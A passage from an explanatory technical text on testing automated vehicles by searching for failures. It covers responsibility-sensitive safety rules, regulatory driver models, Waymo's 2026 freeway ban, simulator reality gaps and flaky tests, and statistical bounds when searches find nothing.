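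The same threshold would also reject roughly half of the car's crashes, because their average log density is about −10.5. A tester can't use a density threshold to distinguish a far-fetched crash from one of many ordinary ones, so excluding rare kinds of failure requires estimating the total probability of each kind.

### Rules of blame

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, took a different approach. Since no car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, they asked for a guarantee that it will never cause one. Their *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) turns the legal idea of a duty of care into formulas. It rests on five common-sense rules:

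- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, you must.

For the first rule, they calculate how far a car must stay behind the one in front. The worst case is that the front car brakes hard while the rear car is still speeding up and takes a moment to react. The safe distance is

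d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. After that it must brake by at least b_min. The front car may brake by at most b_max. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while reacting, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

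When the gap drops below d, the situation is *dangerous*, and the rear car must make the *proper response*, which is to brake by at least b_min after the response time. A proof by induction shows that this prevents collisions. The rear car starts at a safe distance. Whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the proper response either restores a safe distance or stops the car before it hits anything. The same conditions then hold the next time the situation becomes dangerous.

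Everything depends on the chosen limits. Take a rear car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and a front car at 20, with ρ = 0.75 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 6 and b_max = 8, all three in metres per second squared. These values are only for illustration. The safe distance is then

22.5 + 0.6 + 82.7 − 25 ≈ 81 metres.

If the front car could brake infinitely hard, the last term would vanish and the distance would rise to about 106 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this treats every car ahead as stationary, and that traffic couldn't flow normally under such a rule. A lower b_max lets cars drive closer together, but the guarantee then covers less of the braking that happens on real roads. The researchers want regulators to set these values because they determine what each driver may assume about the others.

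### A cut-in, worked through

Now suppose the car at 30 metres per second is the system under test, and the slower car moves into its lane from the side and stays at 20. Under RSS, two cars are in danger only when they are too close both along the road and sideways. The distance that became unsafe last determines the proper response.

If the other car cuts in 100 metres ahead, it is already in the lane when the gap falls below 81 metres. The distance along the road becomes unsafe last, so the car under test must brake. If the other car cuts in 20 metres ahead, the gap along the road is already too short, and the sideways distance becomes unsafe last. Both cars must then stop moving sideways towards each other. The car under test wasn't moving sideways, so this part of RSS requires nothing else from it. It could hit the other car without braking and still have responded properly.

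The rule about avoidable accidents closes this gap. If the other car keeps coming and the car under test can manoeuvre to prevent the collision without causing another, it must do so.

Braking is enough if the gap is at least

(v_r − v_f) × t + (v_r − v_f)² / (2b),

where t is the delay before braking and b is how hard the car brakes. The first term is the distance by which the gap shrinks during the delay, and the second is how much it shrinks while the car slows to the other's speed. For a good human driver, suppose t = 0.75 seconds and b = 6. The driver needs 7.5 + 8.3, or about 15.8 metres. An automated car with t = 0.1 and b = 8 would need only about 7.3 metres.

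| Gap at the cut-in | Must it brake under RSS, without the rule on avoidable accidents? | And with that rule? | Can the human driver avoid it by braking? | Can the automated car? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | yes, once the gap is below 81 m | yes | yes | yes |
| 20 m | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 10 m | no | yes | no | yes |
| 5 m | no | no, braking can't prevent it | no | no |

A falsifier that searches only for a collision might well report the 5-metre cut-in, because it is the surest way to cause one. An engineer would learn almost nothing from that failure, whereas a collision after a 20-metre cut-in would show that the car reacts too slowly or brakes too gently.

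The 10-metre case is harder to judge. If only collisions that a human driver could have prevented count as failures, a collision in this case doesn't count, even though an automated car that reacts in a tenth of a second could have avoided it. People may reasonably expect such a car to make use of its faster reactions.

All of these tests also start from the moment of the cut-in. A careful driver who sees a car drifting towards the lane marking may ease off a second earlier, so that the gap is 20 metres when the other car cuts in. If an automated car does not respond to such signs, a collision it could have avoided would become unavoidable by the time of the cut-in, and a filter applied only from that moment would not count it as a failure.

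### Rewarding the search for finding fault

Corso, Du and colleagues put rules of blame inside the search itself. They started from adaptive stress testing and applied a subset of the RSS rules to a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. At each time step, the rules classify the car's behaviour as proper or improper. A collision then counts as a failure only if

f_imp > f_crit,

where f_imp is the fraction of time steps at which the car behaved improperly and f_crit is a threshold that the tester chooses.

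They also changed the reward so that the penalty for ending without a failure depends on f_imp instead of the distance between the car and the pedestrian. The change is meant to steer the search towards runs in which the car drives badly. The formula as printed subtracts a multiple of f_imp, which would steer the search away from those runs, so the sign is probably a misprint.

They trained one search policy with each reward and ran each policy 1,000 times. With the ordinary reward, the car wasn't at fault in the most common type of collision. In one example, a pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and for more than a quarter of the time steps in most of them. In one, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

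The first part of that result is true by definition, since the new search counts only collisions in which the car did something improper. The experiment showed that these more useful collisions existed and that the search could find them.

Their other change didn't involve blame. It rewards a failure for being different from those already found, using the average distance between the paths that the road users took. In the scene with two cars and two pedestrians, they got these results with the same number of search iterations:

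| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | Reward for different failures |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian moves too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| A car moves too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car follows the other too closely | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures now pointed to possible faults in how the cars drove. This improvement takes little work because the tester doesn't have to write a theory of responsibility. But someone still has to look at the 25 failures and decide which ones matter.

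The blame filter can discard failures that are the car's fault. Corso, Du and colleagues used the RSS rules on keeping distance but not the one on avoidable accidents. Under those rules, a car that never braked for the 20-metre cut-in would have behaved properly throughout, so the search would have discarded the collision. Counting time steps can also hide a short mistake. If a car drives well for 29.5 seconds and badly for the last half second, f_imp is about 1.7%, so with a 5% threshold the car would not be blamed.

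The filter also depends on the choice of parameters. The paper sets the response time to zero because its simulated car had no delay, and warns that industrial users should choose these values carefully because they affect which failures the search finds.

### What a careful driver could have prevented

Regulators also have to decide which failures count. *UN Regulation No. 157* sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane on motorways. It took effect in January 2021, and an amended version followed in January 2023. The United Nations lists 57 parties to it.

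Part of the regulation works like a closed contract. According to a copy of the original text on Lexploria, the minimum following distance is the car's speed multiplied by a time gap from a table. At 60 km/h the gap is 1.6 seconds, so the minimum distance is 26.7 metres. RSS with the parameters used above would require about 23 metres between two cars at that speed. A tester can check the regulation's rule at every speed in the table without deciding who would be to blame for a crash.

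No table can cover every situation on a motorway. For conditions the regulation doesn't specify, it requires the automated system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, explains that the regulation provides two models for three types of motorway event. The models separate preventable situations, in which the automated system has to avoid an accident, from the rest. Under ISO 34502, an international standard on testing automated driving with scenarios, a system should similarly avoid accidents that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

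A driver model is a set of numbers, like the 0.75 seconds and 6 metres per second squared used for the human driver in the cut-in. The tester replays each failure with the driver model in place of the system under test, and counts the failure only if the model avoids the collision. Failures that count are far more informative, because a car at least as good as the model would produce none of them.

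A drawback of using a reference driver is that the standard allows every crash that a good human couldn't have prevented, including some that the machine could have. The driver model may also be more or less capable than a real driver, because it describes reflexes much better than judgement. It can be used to predict how soon a driver brakes for a car that cuts in, but it is harder to specify what a careful driver does on seeing a ball roll into the road.

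Testers usually decide what is "foreseeable" from records of past driving and expert opinion. A hazard missing from both would not count as foreseeable, even if it turned out to be common in a city where the cars had never driven.

### Why an unlikely failure can still matter

Finding a failure proves little about how safe the car is, but engineers often want to improve the car rather than judge it, and even a rare failure can help them do that. The run shows exactly what the software did, and the same mistake may cause other, more likely failures.

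For example, a single 10-metre error would almost never occur under the normal model of sensor noise, but the crash it causes shows that the car averages its readings without checking for absurd ones. An engineer could fix that in an afternoon, and the fix would help against any glitch that produces one wild reading.

Other repairs take more work or create new risks. Katz and colleagues describe how changes to the rules in TCAS can affect collision risk and the number of alarms in ways that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis before approval. A car that brakes earlier to prevent one improbable collision may get hit from behind more often. The probability of a failure therefore matters even to an engineer, at least when the repair takes significant work or could cause other problems.

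A tester who discards a failure because a disturbance model gives it a near-zero probability is relying on the model's least reliable estimates. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a target of one death per billion hours of driving, and estimate that confirming it on the road would take about 30 billion miles, which is more data than anyone has. A probability of one in a billion is therefore mostly extrapolated from ordinary driving. As the comparison of normal and Cauchy errors showed, two models that are similar near the middle can give vastly different probabilities for extreme values.

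A failure's low probability is no defence against an attacker, who chooses unlikely inputs on purpose. Under ordinary noise, the car that averages ten readings crashes in about 0.08% of runs. Such noise would rarely make all ten readings about 1 metre too long, but an attacker who found a way to do so would make the car crash about half the time.

An attacker is better modelled by what they can do than by how likely they are to do it. If the attacker's equipment can shift each reading by at most half a metre, the same car crashes in about 6% of runs. An engineer could then require the car to stay safe for every shift up to that limit, however unlikely. That requirement is again a closed contract, so one counterexample within the limit would show that the defence doesn't work. But the limit is a guess about the attacker's equipment, and better equipment would make it obsolete.

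### Waymo in November 2026

Waymo's record illustrates both sides of the argument. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. In Waymo's own analysis, they were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

These rates still imply about 180 injury crashes. Each is a counterexample to the claim that a Waymo car is never in an injury crash, so no search is needed to find one. Yet the cars did much better than the human average. Someone who knew only that a Waymo car had been in an injury crash would know almost nothing about whether Waymo's cars were more or less dangerous than human drivers.

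The comparison also includes every injury crash in which a car was involved, whoever was at fault. This is reasonable because human drivers meet reckless drivers and careless pedestrians too, so unavoidable crashes appear on both sides.

Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and anyone can download the data. Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be smaller but still large, at about 74%.

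On November 11, 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) describes another case that month, in which a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions.

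The state was right to treat these few incidents as informative, because they pass every filter described above. Roadworks are a normal part of driving, so neither a limit on disturbances nor a likelihood threshold would exclude them. No other driver forced the cars into the closure, and a competent human driver would have stayed out. Cars that are safe on freeways should very rarely enter a closure, and three should certainly not do so at once.

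The problem had also come back after an attempt to fix it. A department spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that similar incidents on May 18 were followed by restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo had paused its freeway service in several cities that month to improve how its cars handle construction zones. One incursion might be a fluke, but further incursions after the fix suggest that it didn't work.

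The 82% figure doesn't contradict the ban. The human crash rates in Waymo's comparison exclude freeways, and the company says it doesn't yet have enough miles on them for a separate comparison. Even a comparison that included freeways might have missed the problem, because it would count crashes and these incidents caused none.

Before its cars can return to freeways, Waymo has to show that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, among other things. Falsification is much better suited to this task than to determining whether the cars are safe in general. A tester could search through variations in cone spacing, signs, lighting and the behaviour of nearby traffic, within ranges taken from real roadworks. Any case in which a Waymo car entered a road that a competent driver would recognise as closed would be a defect to repair.

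## Does a failure found in simulation occur in the real system?

A search through simulated roadworks might find a case in which a Waymo car drives into a closed lane. Before repairing the car, an engineer has to find out whether a real car would do the same or the simulator is wrong. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) calls a simulated failure that doesn't recur in reality a *false alarm*. Engineers lose time on false alarms because they investigate a flaw in the simulator instead of a defect in the car.

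### Why searches find a simulator's mistakes

A falsifier looks for inputs that produce very low robustness scores, and an error in the simulator can produce one just as a real defect can. Suppose a simulator's tyre model wrongly loses all grip when the car brakes hard in a sharp turn. The simulated car slides off the road and its robustness score drops sharply, so the falsifier tries more inputs of the same kind. Developers are also less likely to have noticed such an error, since they mostly compare simulators with ordinary driving.

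Even a random search can return mostly false alarms if real failures are rarer than simulator errors. Suppose the simulator wrongly shows a failure for one input in 10,000, while the real car fails on one in a million. About 100 of every 101 failures found will then be false. If engineers fix half of the car's real failures, the figure rises to 200 of every 201. A simulator accurate enough to test an early prototype may therefore be too inaccurate to test the finished car.

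False counterexamples have four main causes, and each calls for a different check:

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong model of physics or sensors | Simulated tyres grip less than real ones | Repeat the test on a track or in another simulator |
| Runs that don't repeat | A collision happens in one run out of five | Run the same input many times |
| Numerical or time-step error | Coarse time steps lengthen the braking distance | Use smaller steps |
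| Faulty checker | Someone mistyped the requirement | Recheck the run with a separate program |

### Replaying simulated failures on a track

The most direct check is to repeat a failing test with the real machine. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2020) did this with a car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving program. They built a detailed virtual copy of a test site in Concord, California, and used it to search for failures in simulation.

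In the test scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates partway and then walks on. The search varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The car's centre, which is 2.1 metres behind its front bumper, had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's centre. About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests violated this requirement.

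They chose seven of these tests for the track, where a motor pulled a dummy pedestrian across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes, so they managed only 23 runs:

| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, but close to failing tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed, far from any failing test | 2 | 5 | 0 |

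Both failures found in simulation recurred in the real car. One failure occurred in two of four runs and the other in three of four. The car hit the dummy in one run. If the simulated verdicts had been unrelated to the real outcomes, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, although repeated runs of the same test aren't fully independent. The five-in-eight failure rate comes from two tests of one car, so it is a poor guide to other systems.

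An engineer who replays a failure only once could easily dismiss a real defect. If the failure recurs in half of all runs, the engineer has a 1 in 2 chance of missing it with one replay, but only a 1 in 16 chance with four.

A failure that recurs in the real system may also have a different cause there. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo didn't detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second. In the other unsafe run of the same test, the fault was in Apollo's planning, which kept switching between yielding to the dummy and going ahead. At most one of these causes can match what went wrong in the simulation, so an engineer has to compare causes as well as outcomes.

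Some of the differences came from the track equipment. For instance, a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To exclude such errors, Fremont and colleagues measured the actual conditions in four track runs and simulated each set five times. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator modeled a slight uphill slope incorrectly.

The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, on a measure based on the worst deviation in position or timing. A simulated verdict is guaranteed to hold for the real car only if its robustness margin is larger than this difference. The largest margin in the seven simulated tests was 3.45 metres, so none of the verdicts was guaranteed to carry over.

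### Finding the part of the simulator that is wrong

Replacing the simulation with reality one part at a time can show where an error comes from. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared four ways of testing a small vehicle equipped with a camera and a laser scanner. One used only software, another connected the real vehicle to a simulated world, a third mixed real and simulated surroundings, and the last was entirely real. It compared the vehicle's movement, perception and behavior across the four, and identified conditions under which failures in one kind of test didn't occur in another.

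If a failure disappears as soon as the real vehicle replaces the simulated one, the likely cause is the simulator's model of motion. If it disappears only when real camera images replace simulated ones, the likely cause is the sensor model.

How much to trust a simulated failure also depends on which part of the system failed. Engineers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) considered perception especially hard to test in simulation. A simulator that is good enough for testing how a car plans its route may be unsuitable for testing how it recognises a pedestrian.

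### Checking with a second simulator

Running the failing input in a second simulator costs much less than hiring a test track. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports a recommendation to use several simulators, and *SimFusion* (2026) applies the idea using simulators of different fidelity, meaning how closely they imitate reality. A tester could search for failures in a fast, crude simulator and use a slow, detailed one only to confirm them.

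Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 100 simulated failures also occur in the real system, and that the second simulator reproduces 90% of these and 20% of the other 50. It then reproduces 55 failures, of which 45, or 82%, are real. A tester who keeps only those 55 discards five real failures.

The benefit depends on the simulators having different errors. If both use the same simplified tyre model, both will produce the same false skid.

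### Failures that come and go

The definition of a counterexample assumes that an input x always produces the same run f(x), but many simulators can produce different runs from the same input. A test is *flaky* if its result can vary for the same input. The variation can come from the order in which parallel computations finish, delays in processing images, or tiny rounding differences that grow during a run. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) cites a study of driving simulators by Amini and colleagues in which up to 74% of tests were flaky in some set-ups.

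A search makes the problem worse because it keeps the lowest score, which is often low partly by luck. Suppose 1,000 inputs all have a true robustness of 3, but random variation in the simulator changes each run's score with a standard deviation of 1. Each run then has about a 1 in 740 chance of failing. A search that runs each input once has a 74% chance of reporting at least one failure, although rerunning the failing input would give a score of about 3 on average.

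A flaky failure may still occur in the real system, because the system under test can itself behave randomly. For example, an elevator controller made by the Spanish company Orona uses a randomised algorithm to assign an elevator to each call. Valle and colleagues tested it in a deterministic simulator, so the variation comes from the controller and would also occur in a real building.

In *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, Jodat (2026) learned readable rules that describe which conditions lead to passes and failures. Flakiness in the data had little effect on these rules, so engineers can use them to help sort flaky results. But a rule learned from a simulator can describe a flaw in the simulator.

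### Shrinking a flaky failure

*Delta debugging* shortens a failing test to the part needed to reproduce the failure by repeatedly removing a piece and checking whether the test still fails. Valle and colleagues illustrate it with a small rover that follows a circuit of 20 waypoints and leaves the track at the 17th, so the last three are irrelevant. The rover still fails when it starts at the ninth or 13th waypoint, but not at the 15th, so the program selects the 14th as the starting point. An engineer then has four waypoints to examine instead of 20.

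With a flaky test, a single run can't show whether a removed piece mattered. Valle and colleagues therefore run the original test 30 times and group similar failures, since one test can fail in several ways. They normally target the largest group. For final acceptance, a shortened test is also run 30 times, and it must produce the target failure often enough, with failures that don't differ detectably from the originals.

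If the original test produces the target failure in 15 of 30 runs, the shortened one must produce it in at least 12. A faster version of the method tries most cuts only once and backtracks if the full check later fails. Another version also looks for natural starting points, such as moments when every elevator is stationary.

They tried the method on the elevator controller, the rover, and a robot arm controlled by GR00T N1.7, an Nvidia model that turns images and instructions into movements. These are the average results for the version that looks for natural starting points:

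| System | Reduction in the time needed to reach the failure | Runs of the shortened test that reproduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Elevators, six tests | 83–96% | 95–100% |
| Rover, three circuits | 60–84% | 93–100% |
| Robot arm, three tasks | 93% | 75–99% |

The shortened tests reproduced the failures more often than the originals did. Valle and colleagues suggest that a long run gives random variation more time to build up, so cutting the early part removes much of it. Their acceptance rule probably contributes too, because it rejects shortened tests that fail much less often than the original and accepts those that fail more often.

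Using fewer runs per check saves time but can produce a shortened test that reproduces the failure less reliably. On one rover circuit, the test produced with ten runs per check reproduced the failure only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the test produced with 30. The whole procedure took about 2 hours with ten runs per check and 3.3 hours with 30. Using 40 runs took 12 hours and gave no better result.

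A short test that fails reliably in simulation is much easier to replay on a real machine. But that consistency doesn't make the failure more likely to occur on the machine, because a bug in the simulator's physics may also cause a failure every time.

### Errors from the time step

Simulators calculate motion in small steps of time, and the steps themselves can cause a failure. A car braking from 30 metres per second at 6 metres per second squared stops in 75 metres. A simple simulator might move the car during each step at the speed it had when the step began. This slightly exaggerates the distance, because the car is slowing down throughout the step:

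| Time step | Simulated stopping distance | Result with an obstacle 76 metres away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 76.5 m | collision |
| 0.05 s | 75.75 m | stops in time |
| 0.01 s | 75.15 m | stops in time |

Rerunning a failure with a smaller step is therefore an easy and useful check. The developers of zlscheck, a tool in the 2021 ARCH competition, had rewritten the competition's models using this simple stepping method. They reran every counterexample on the original models and discarded those that no longer failed (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021, *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*).

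That year the organisers reran the reported inputs for the first time. They rejected many of FalCAuN's results because the tool ignored what happened between its observation points. They confirmed 12 of the 46 violations it reported for AT6a, the requirement that combines engine speed and road speed, and none of the 49 it reported for AT6b. When rerun, the inputs for these requirements had an average robustness of about 18, so the system typically met the requirements by a fairly small margin.

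FalCAuN can now use the highest and lowest values between its observation points. Khandait and colleagues explain that this prevents the error unless the requirement places one time operator inside another. CC4, a requirement on the gap between two cars, nests three time operators, and the organisers still couldn't confirm all of FalCAuN's results for it in 2026.

### When the checker is wrong

The program that decides whether a run failed can contain mistakes too. In a 2021 competition, the toolbox Breach reported a false violation because someone had copied the requirement incorrectly. The organisers' checker was part of FalStar, another competing tool, and used FalStar's wrong time limits for one requirement, so it initially rejected correct results from other participants.

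In 2026, the checker wrongly rejected more counterexamples because the file format had rounded their throttle angles up to 61.2 degrees. A tester who trusted the checker in either case would have discarded genuine counterexamples.

A more lenient checker can instead confirm violations that did not occur. To allow for small numerical differences, the 2021 checker accepted a reported violation of AT1 if its robustness was no higher than about 1.2. That tolerance was nearly six times the amount by which full throttle breaks the limit. The run described earlier that eased off the throttle passed with a robustness of 0.42, but it would have counted as a confirmed failure if a tool had reported it as one.

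A separately written checker is useful because it is less likely to repeat the same mistake. Canedo adds that a checker can safely read an aircraft's position from a simulator, as long as the simulator is separate from the software under test.

### Failures that the simulator can't produce

A simulator can also make a system look safer than it is, which *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* calls *false confidence*. One of the track tests in Concord passed in simulation with a minimum distance of 5.85 metres, but in the first run on the track, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy. The next two runs were safe, so a single track run might also have missed the problem.

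Some real failures cannot occur in a simulator. To save computing time, a simulator may skip the camera and laser images and give the driving software a perfect list of nearby objects. The track collision began when Apollo failed to detect the dummy, so it could not have happened the same way in such a simulator. No falsifier could have found it there, however many simulations it ran, and robustness values would not have indicated the risk.

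More detailed simulators reduce the problem but don't remove it. The engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* mentioned that lighting, shadows and reflections are difficult or resource-intensive to reproduce. Some discussed 3D Gaussian splatting, which builds realistic scenes from photographs but still reproduces reflections and shape-changing objects poorly.

Engineers can also rebuild scenes from driving logs and crash reports, an approach listed in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. A rebuilt scene can add a hazard that the simulator lacked, and a falsifier can then search for variations on it. However, this works only for hazards that a vehicle has already encountered on a real road.

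## What can be concluded when the search finds nothing?

Ten random searches found no violation of AT1 in 15,000 simulations, although a driver can violate it by applying full throttle without braking. A tester who saw only these results would be wrong to conclude that the car never exceeds the limit, though the results do support a narrower conclusion.

### The bound after N passes

Suppose a share p of all permitted inputs causes a failure. If the tester picks inputs uniformly at random, and each pick is independent of the others, then one test passes with probability 1 − p and N tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. That probability falls to 5% when

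p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 15,000 passes the bound is 0.0002, or one input in 5,000. If the true share of failing inputs were higher, 15,000 passes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the share is no higher than the bound.

The samples for AT1 seem to meet the conditions. Khandait and colleagues describe the random strategy as having no optimisation, so earlier results shouldn't affect later inputs. *Inside the Box*, Khandait's 2022 master's thesis, appears to report the same searches, with the running example's seven throttle and three brake control points. Each search in the thesis had 2,000 simulations, and the competition seems to have cut them off at 1,500. Counting all 20,000 passes lowers the bound to 0.00015.

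Corso and colleagues give a different bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality:

Pr[p ≥ p₀] ≤ 2e^(−2N·p₀²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% with N = 15,000 gives p₀ ≈ 0.011, about 55 times the exact bound. Both bounds are valid. Hoeffding's inequality also works when some tests fail, but it is much less precise when none do. Bringing the Hoeffding bound down to 0.0002 would take about 46 million passing tests.

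A Bayesian tester starts with a belief about p and updates it after every test. If all values of p seem equally likely at first, 15,000 passes leave a 95% probability that p is below 0.0002, almost the same bound as before. The tester can also base the starting belief on other knowledge, such as results for an earlier version of the car, but if that belief is overconfident, the bound will be too.

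### A share of the inputs is not a risk

The bound applies to the share of the input box that fails, and for AT1 that share is probably far below 0.0002. Only six of the ten numbers affect the first 20 seconds, and even full throttle exceeds the limit by just 0.2. As an illustration, if a violation required each of the six to be in the 5% of its range closest to the extreme that most favors a violation, the failing share would be 0.05^6, or about one in 64 million. 15,000 random tests would then have about a 0.02% chance of finding a failure.

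But drivers don't choose throttle settings uniformly at random. If one drive in 1,000 began with 20 seconds at full throttle, the car would violate AT1 in at least 0.1% of drives, which is five times the 95% bound. The two figures are compatible because they describe different ways of choosing the inputs.

To bound the probability of failure in use, the tester has to draw the inputs from a disturbance model. The same formula then applies, but any error in the model carries over to the result. Showing that fewer than one run in a million fails takes about 3 million runs without a failure. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed.

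The share of inputs that fail also depends on which input signals the tester allows. Based on the random searches, it is roughly 0.007% for the first-gear requirement under the free input rules and 5% under the constrained ones.

### Why an adaptive search doesn't earn this bound

Most falsifiers use earlier results to choose the next input, so their samples aren't independent. A search that settles into a local minimum may spend 1,000 simulations on nearly identical inputs, which provide little evidence about the rest of the input space.

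One example from the competition is CC2, which requires the gap between the last two of five cars to regularly reach 15. Under the constrained rules, ForeSee found no violation in ten searches of up to 1,500 simulations each. Applying the 3/N formula to 15,000 passes would put the share of failing simulations below 0.02%. But random sampling found a violation after 12.4 simulations on average, which suggests a share of about 8%, or 400 times that limit.

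A simple remedy is to set aside part of the budget for independent random tests and calculate the bound from those alone. With 1,000 adaptive simulations and 500 random ones, N is 500 and the bound is 0.6%.

An adaptive search that finds nothing can be good evidence that a system has no failures if the tester knows how often the falsifier succeeds. Suppose the falsifier finds a failure in 90% of systems that have one, and the tester initially gives this system a 50% chance of having one. An unsuccessful search lowers that chance to about 9%. The tester can estimate the success rate by planting known faults and counting how many the search exposes, although real faults may be harder to find.

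### Part-X

In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) point out that falsifiers are fast because they sample selectively, which also makes it hard to draw conclusions when they find nothing. They consider the lack of guarantees a major obstacle to using falsification in certification, so they try to search quickly while also drawing conclusions about untested inputs.

Part-X cuts the input box in half, then simulates a spread of inputs in each half and fits a separate Gaussian process to the robustness values. It also simulates some inputs that the model considers promising. Then it classifies each region by its predictions, with a margin of about two standard deviations:

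| Predicted robustness in the region | Standard deviation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 30 | 3 | satisfying, since 12 − 6 is above 0 |
| −20 to −8 | 3 | violating, since −8 + 6 is below 0 |
| −4 to 15 | 3 | undecided |

Part-X halves the undecided regions and repeats the process until it runs out of simulations or every region is either classified or too small to split. It also keeps testing the classified regions and reverses a classification if new results contradict it. At the end, it estimates what share of the box fails.

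The samples don't have to be independent, because the estimate comes from the models. Part-X can also analyse tests that another falsifier has already run, without new simulations. Pedrielli, Khandait and colleagues (2023) describe the result as "formal functional performance guarantees" in the later journal version, *Part-X*. How far a tester can rely on these guarantees depends on how well the Gaussian processes predict robustness.

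Part-X worked fairly well on functions of two variables. Khandait tested it on one function whose failing inputs form separate islands, using 5,000 evaluations per run, and estimated the islands' total area at 17.65 out of 100. A random sample of 250,000 inputs gave 17.03. The standard error of the Part-X estimate across 50 repeats was about 0.00002, so the repeats differed far less from each other than from the random sample. A tester therefore can't use close agreement between repeats as evidence that the estimate is right.

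### Bounds of zero for requirements that fail

Part-X was the only method in the 2026 competition that gave bounds on the share of inputs that fail. Khandait and colleagues report these bounds without analysing them in depth, but the random-sampling results can be used to check them. For example, if random sampling finds ten failures in 2,513 simulations, the share of inputs that fail is probably around 0.4%.

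| Requirement (free rules unless stated) | Share failing, from random sampling | Part-X searches that found a failure | Part-X's 95% bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds | 13% | 10 of 10 | 9.5% to 18% |
| AT1 | none in 15,000 | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0.07% |
| AT6b | 0.4% | 10 of 10 | 9.5% to 29% |
| CCx (five cars) | 0.1% | 9 of 10 | 0 to 0 |
| Second gear for 2.5 seconds, constrained rules | 1.3% | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 |
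| Fourth gear for 2.5 seconds | 0.02% | 3 of 10 | 0 to 0.004% |
| First gear for 2.5 seconds | 0.007% | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 |

The first two rows look reasonable, but the others don't. A single counterexample doesn't strictly contradict a failing share of zero, because one point has no volume. But random sampling would essentially never hit a set with no volume, and it found violations of CCx in seven out of ten searches.

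Bounds like these matter most when a search finds nothing. Under the free rules, Part-X found no violation of four requirements: the first-gear requirement, CC4, and those for the steam condenser and the F-16. It gave an upper bound of zero for all four, but other methods have found violations of each. Some of those methods may have used input signals outside the range that Part-X searched. That doesn't explain the first-gear result, because random sampling found a violation using the same control points.

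Rounding can't explain the zeros either. The smallest nonzero bounds in the results are 0.000027 and 0.000036, which suggests rounding to six decimal places. A printed zero would then be a value of at most 0.0000005, and the true share for CCx is probably about 2,000 times that.

The number of inputs is a more likely cause. A test of CCx consists of 20 numbers, and halving each range once would produce about a million regions. Part-X had 2,000 simulations and used at least 20 per region, so it could cover at most 100 regions. It classifies a region as violating only if it predicts that nearly all of the region will fail, so a small pocket of failures can remain inside a large undecided region. The algorithm printed in Pedrielli and colleagues' paper counts only violating regions towards the final share. If all ten searches return zero, an interval based on the spread between their results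 has no width.

The error for AT6b needs another explanation, because the lower bound is more than 20 times too high. Khandait found that counting undecided regions as failures roughly doubled the estimate for the function with separate islands, and something similar may have happened with AT6b. No single counting rule explains both kinds of error, so the Gaussian processes may be predicting poorly with so many inputs.

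The F-16 requirement is more puzzling because its only inputs are the aircraft's three starting angles. Four methods found violations in all ten searches in 2026, taking between 46 and 389 simulations on average, but random sampling found none in 20,000 simulations in Khandait's experiments. The failures may lie in a corner of the input box, as they do for AT1. ATheNA's developers wrote a score by hand for this requirement that favours the largest roll and the smallest pitch, which fits that explanation. But the participants ran their own experiments, so their set-ups may have differed, and the competition's checker doesn't yet support this model.

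### Measuring how well the tests fill the space

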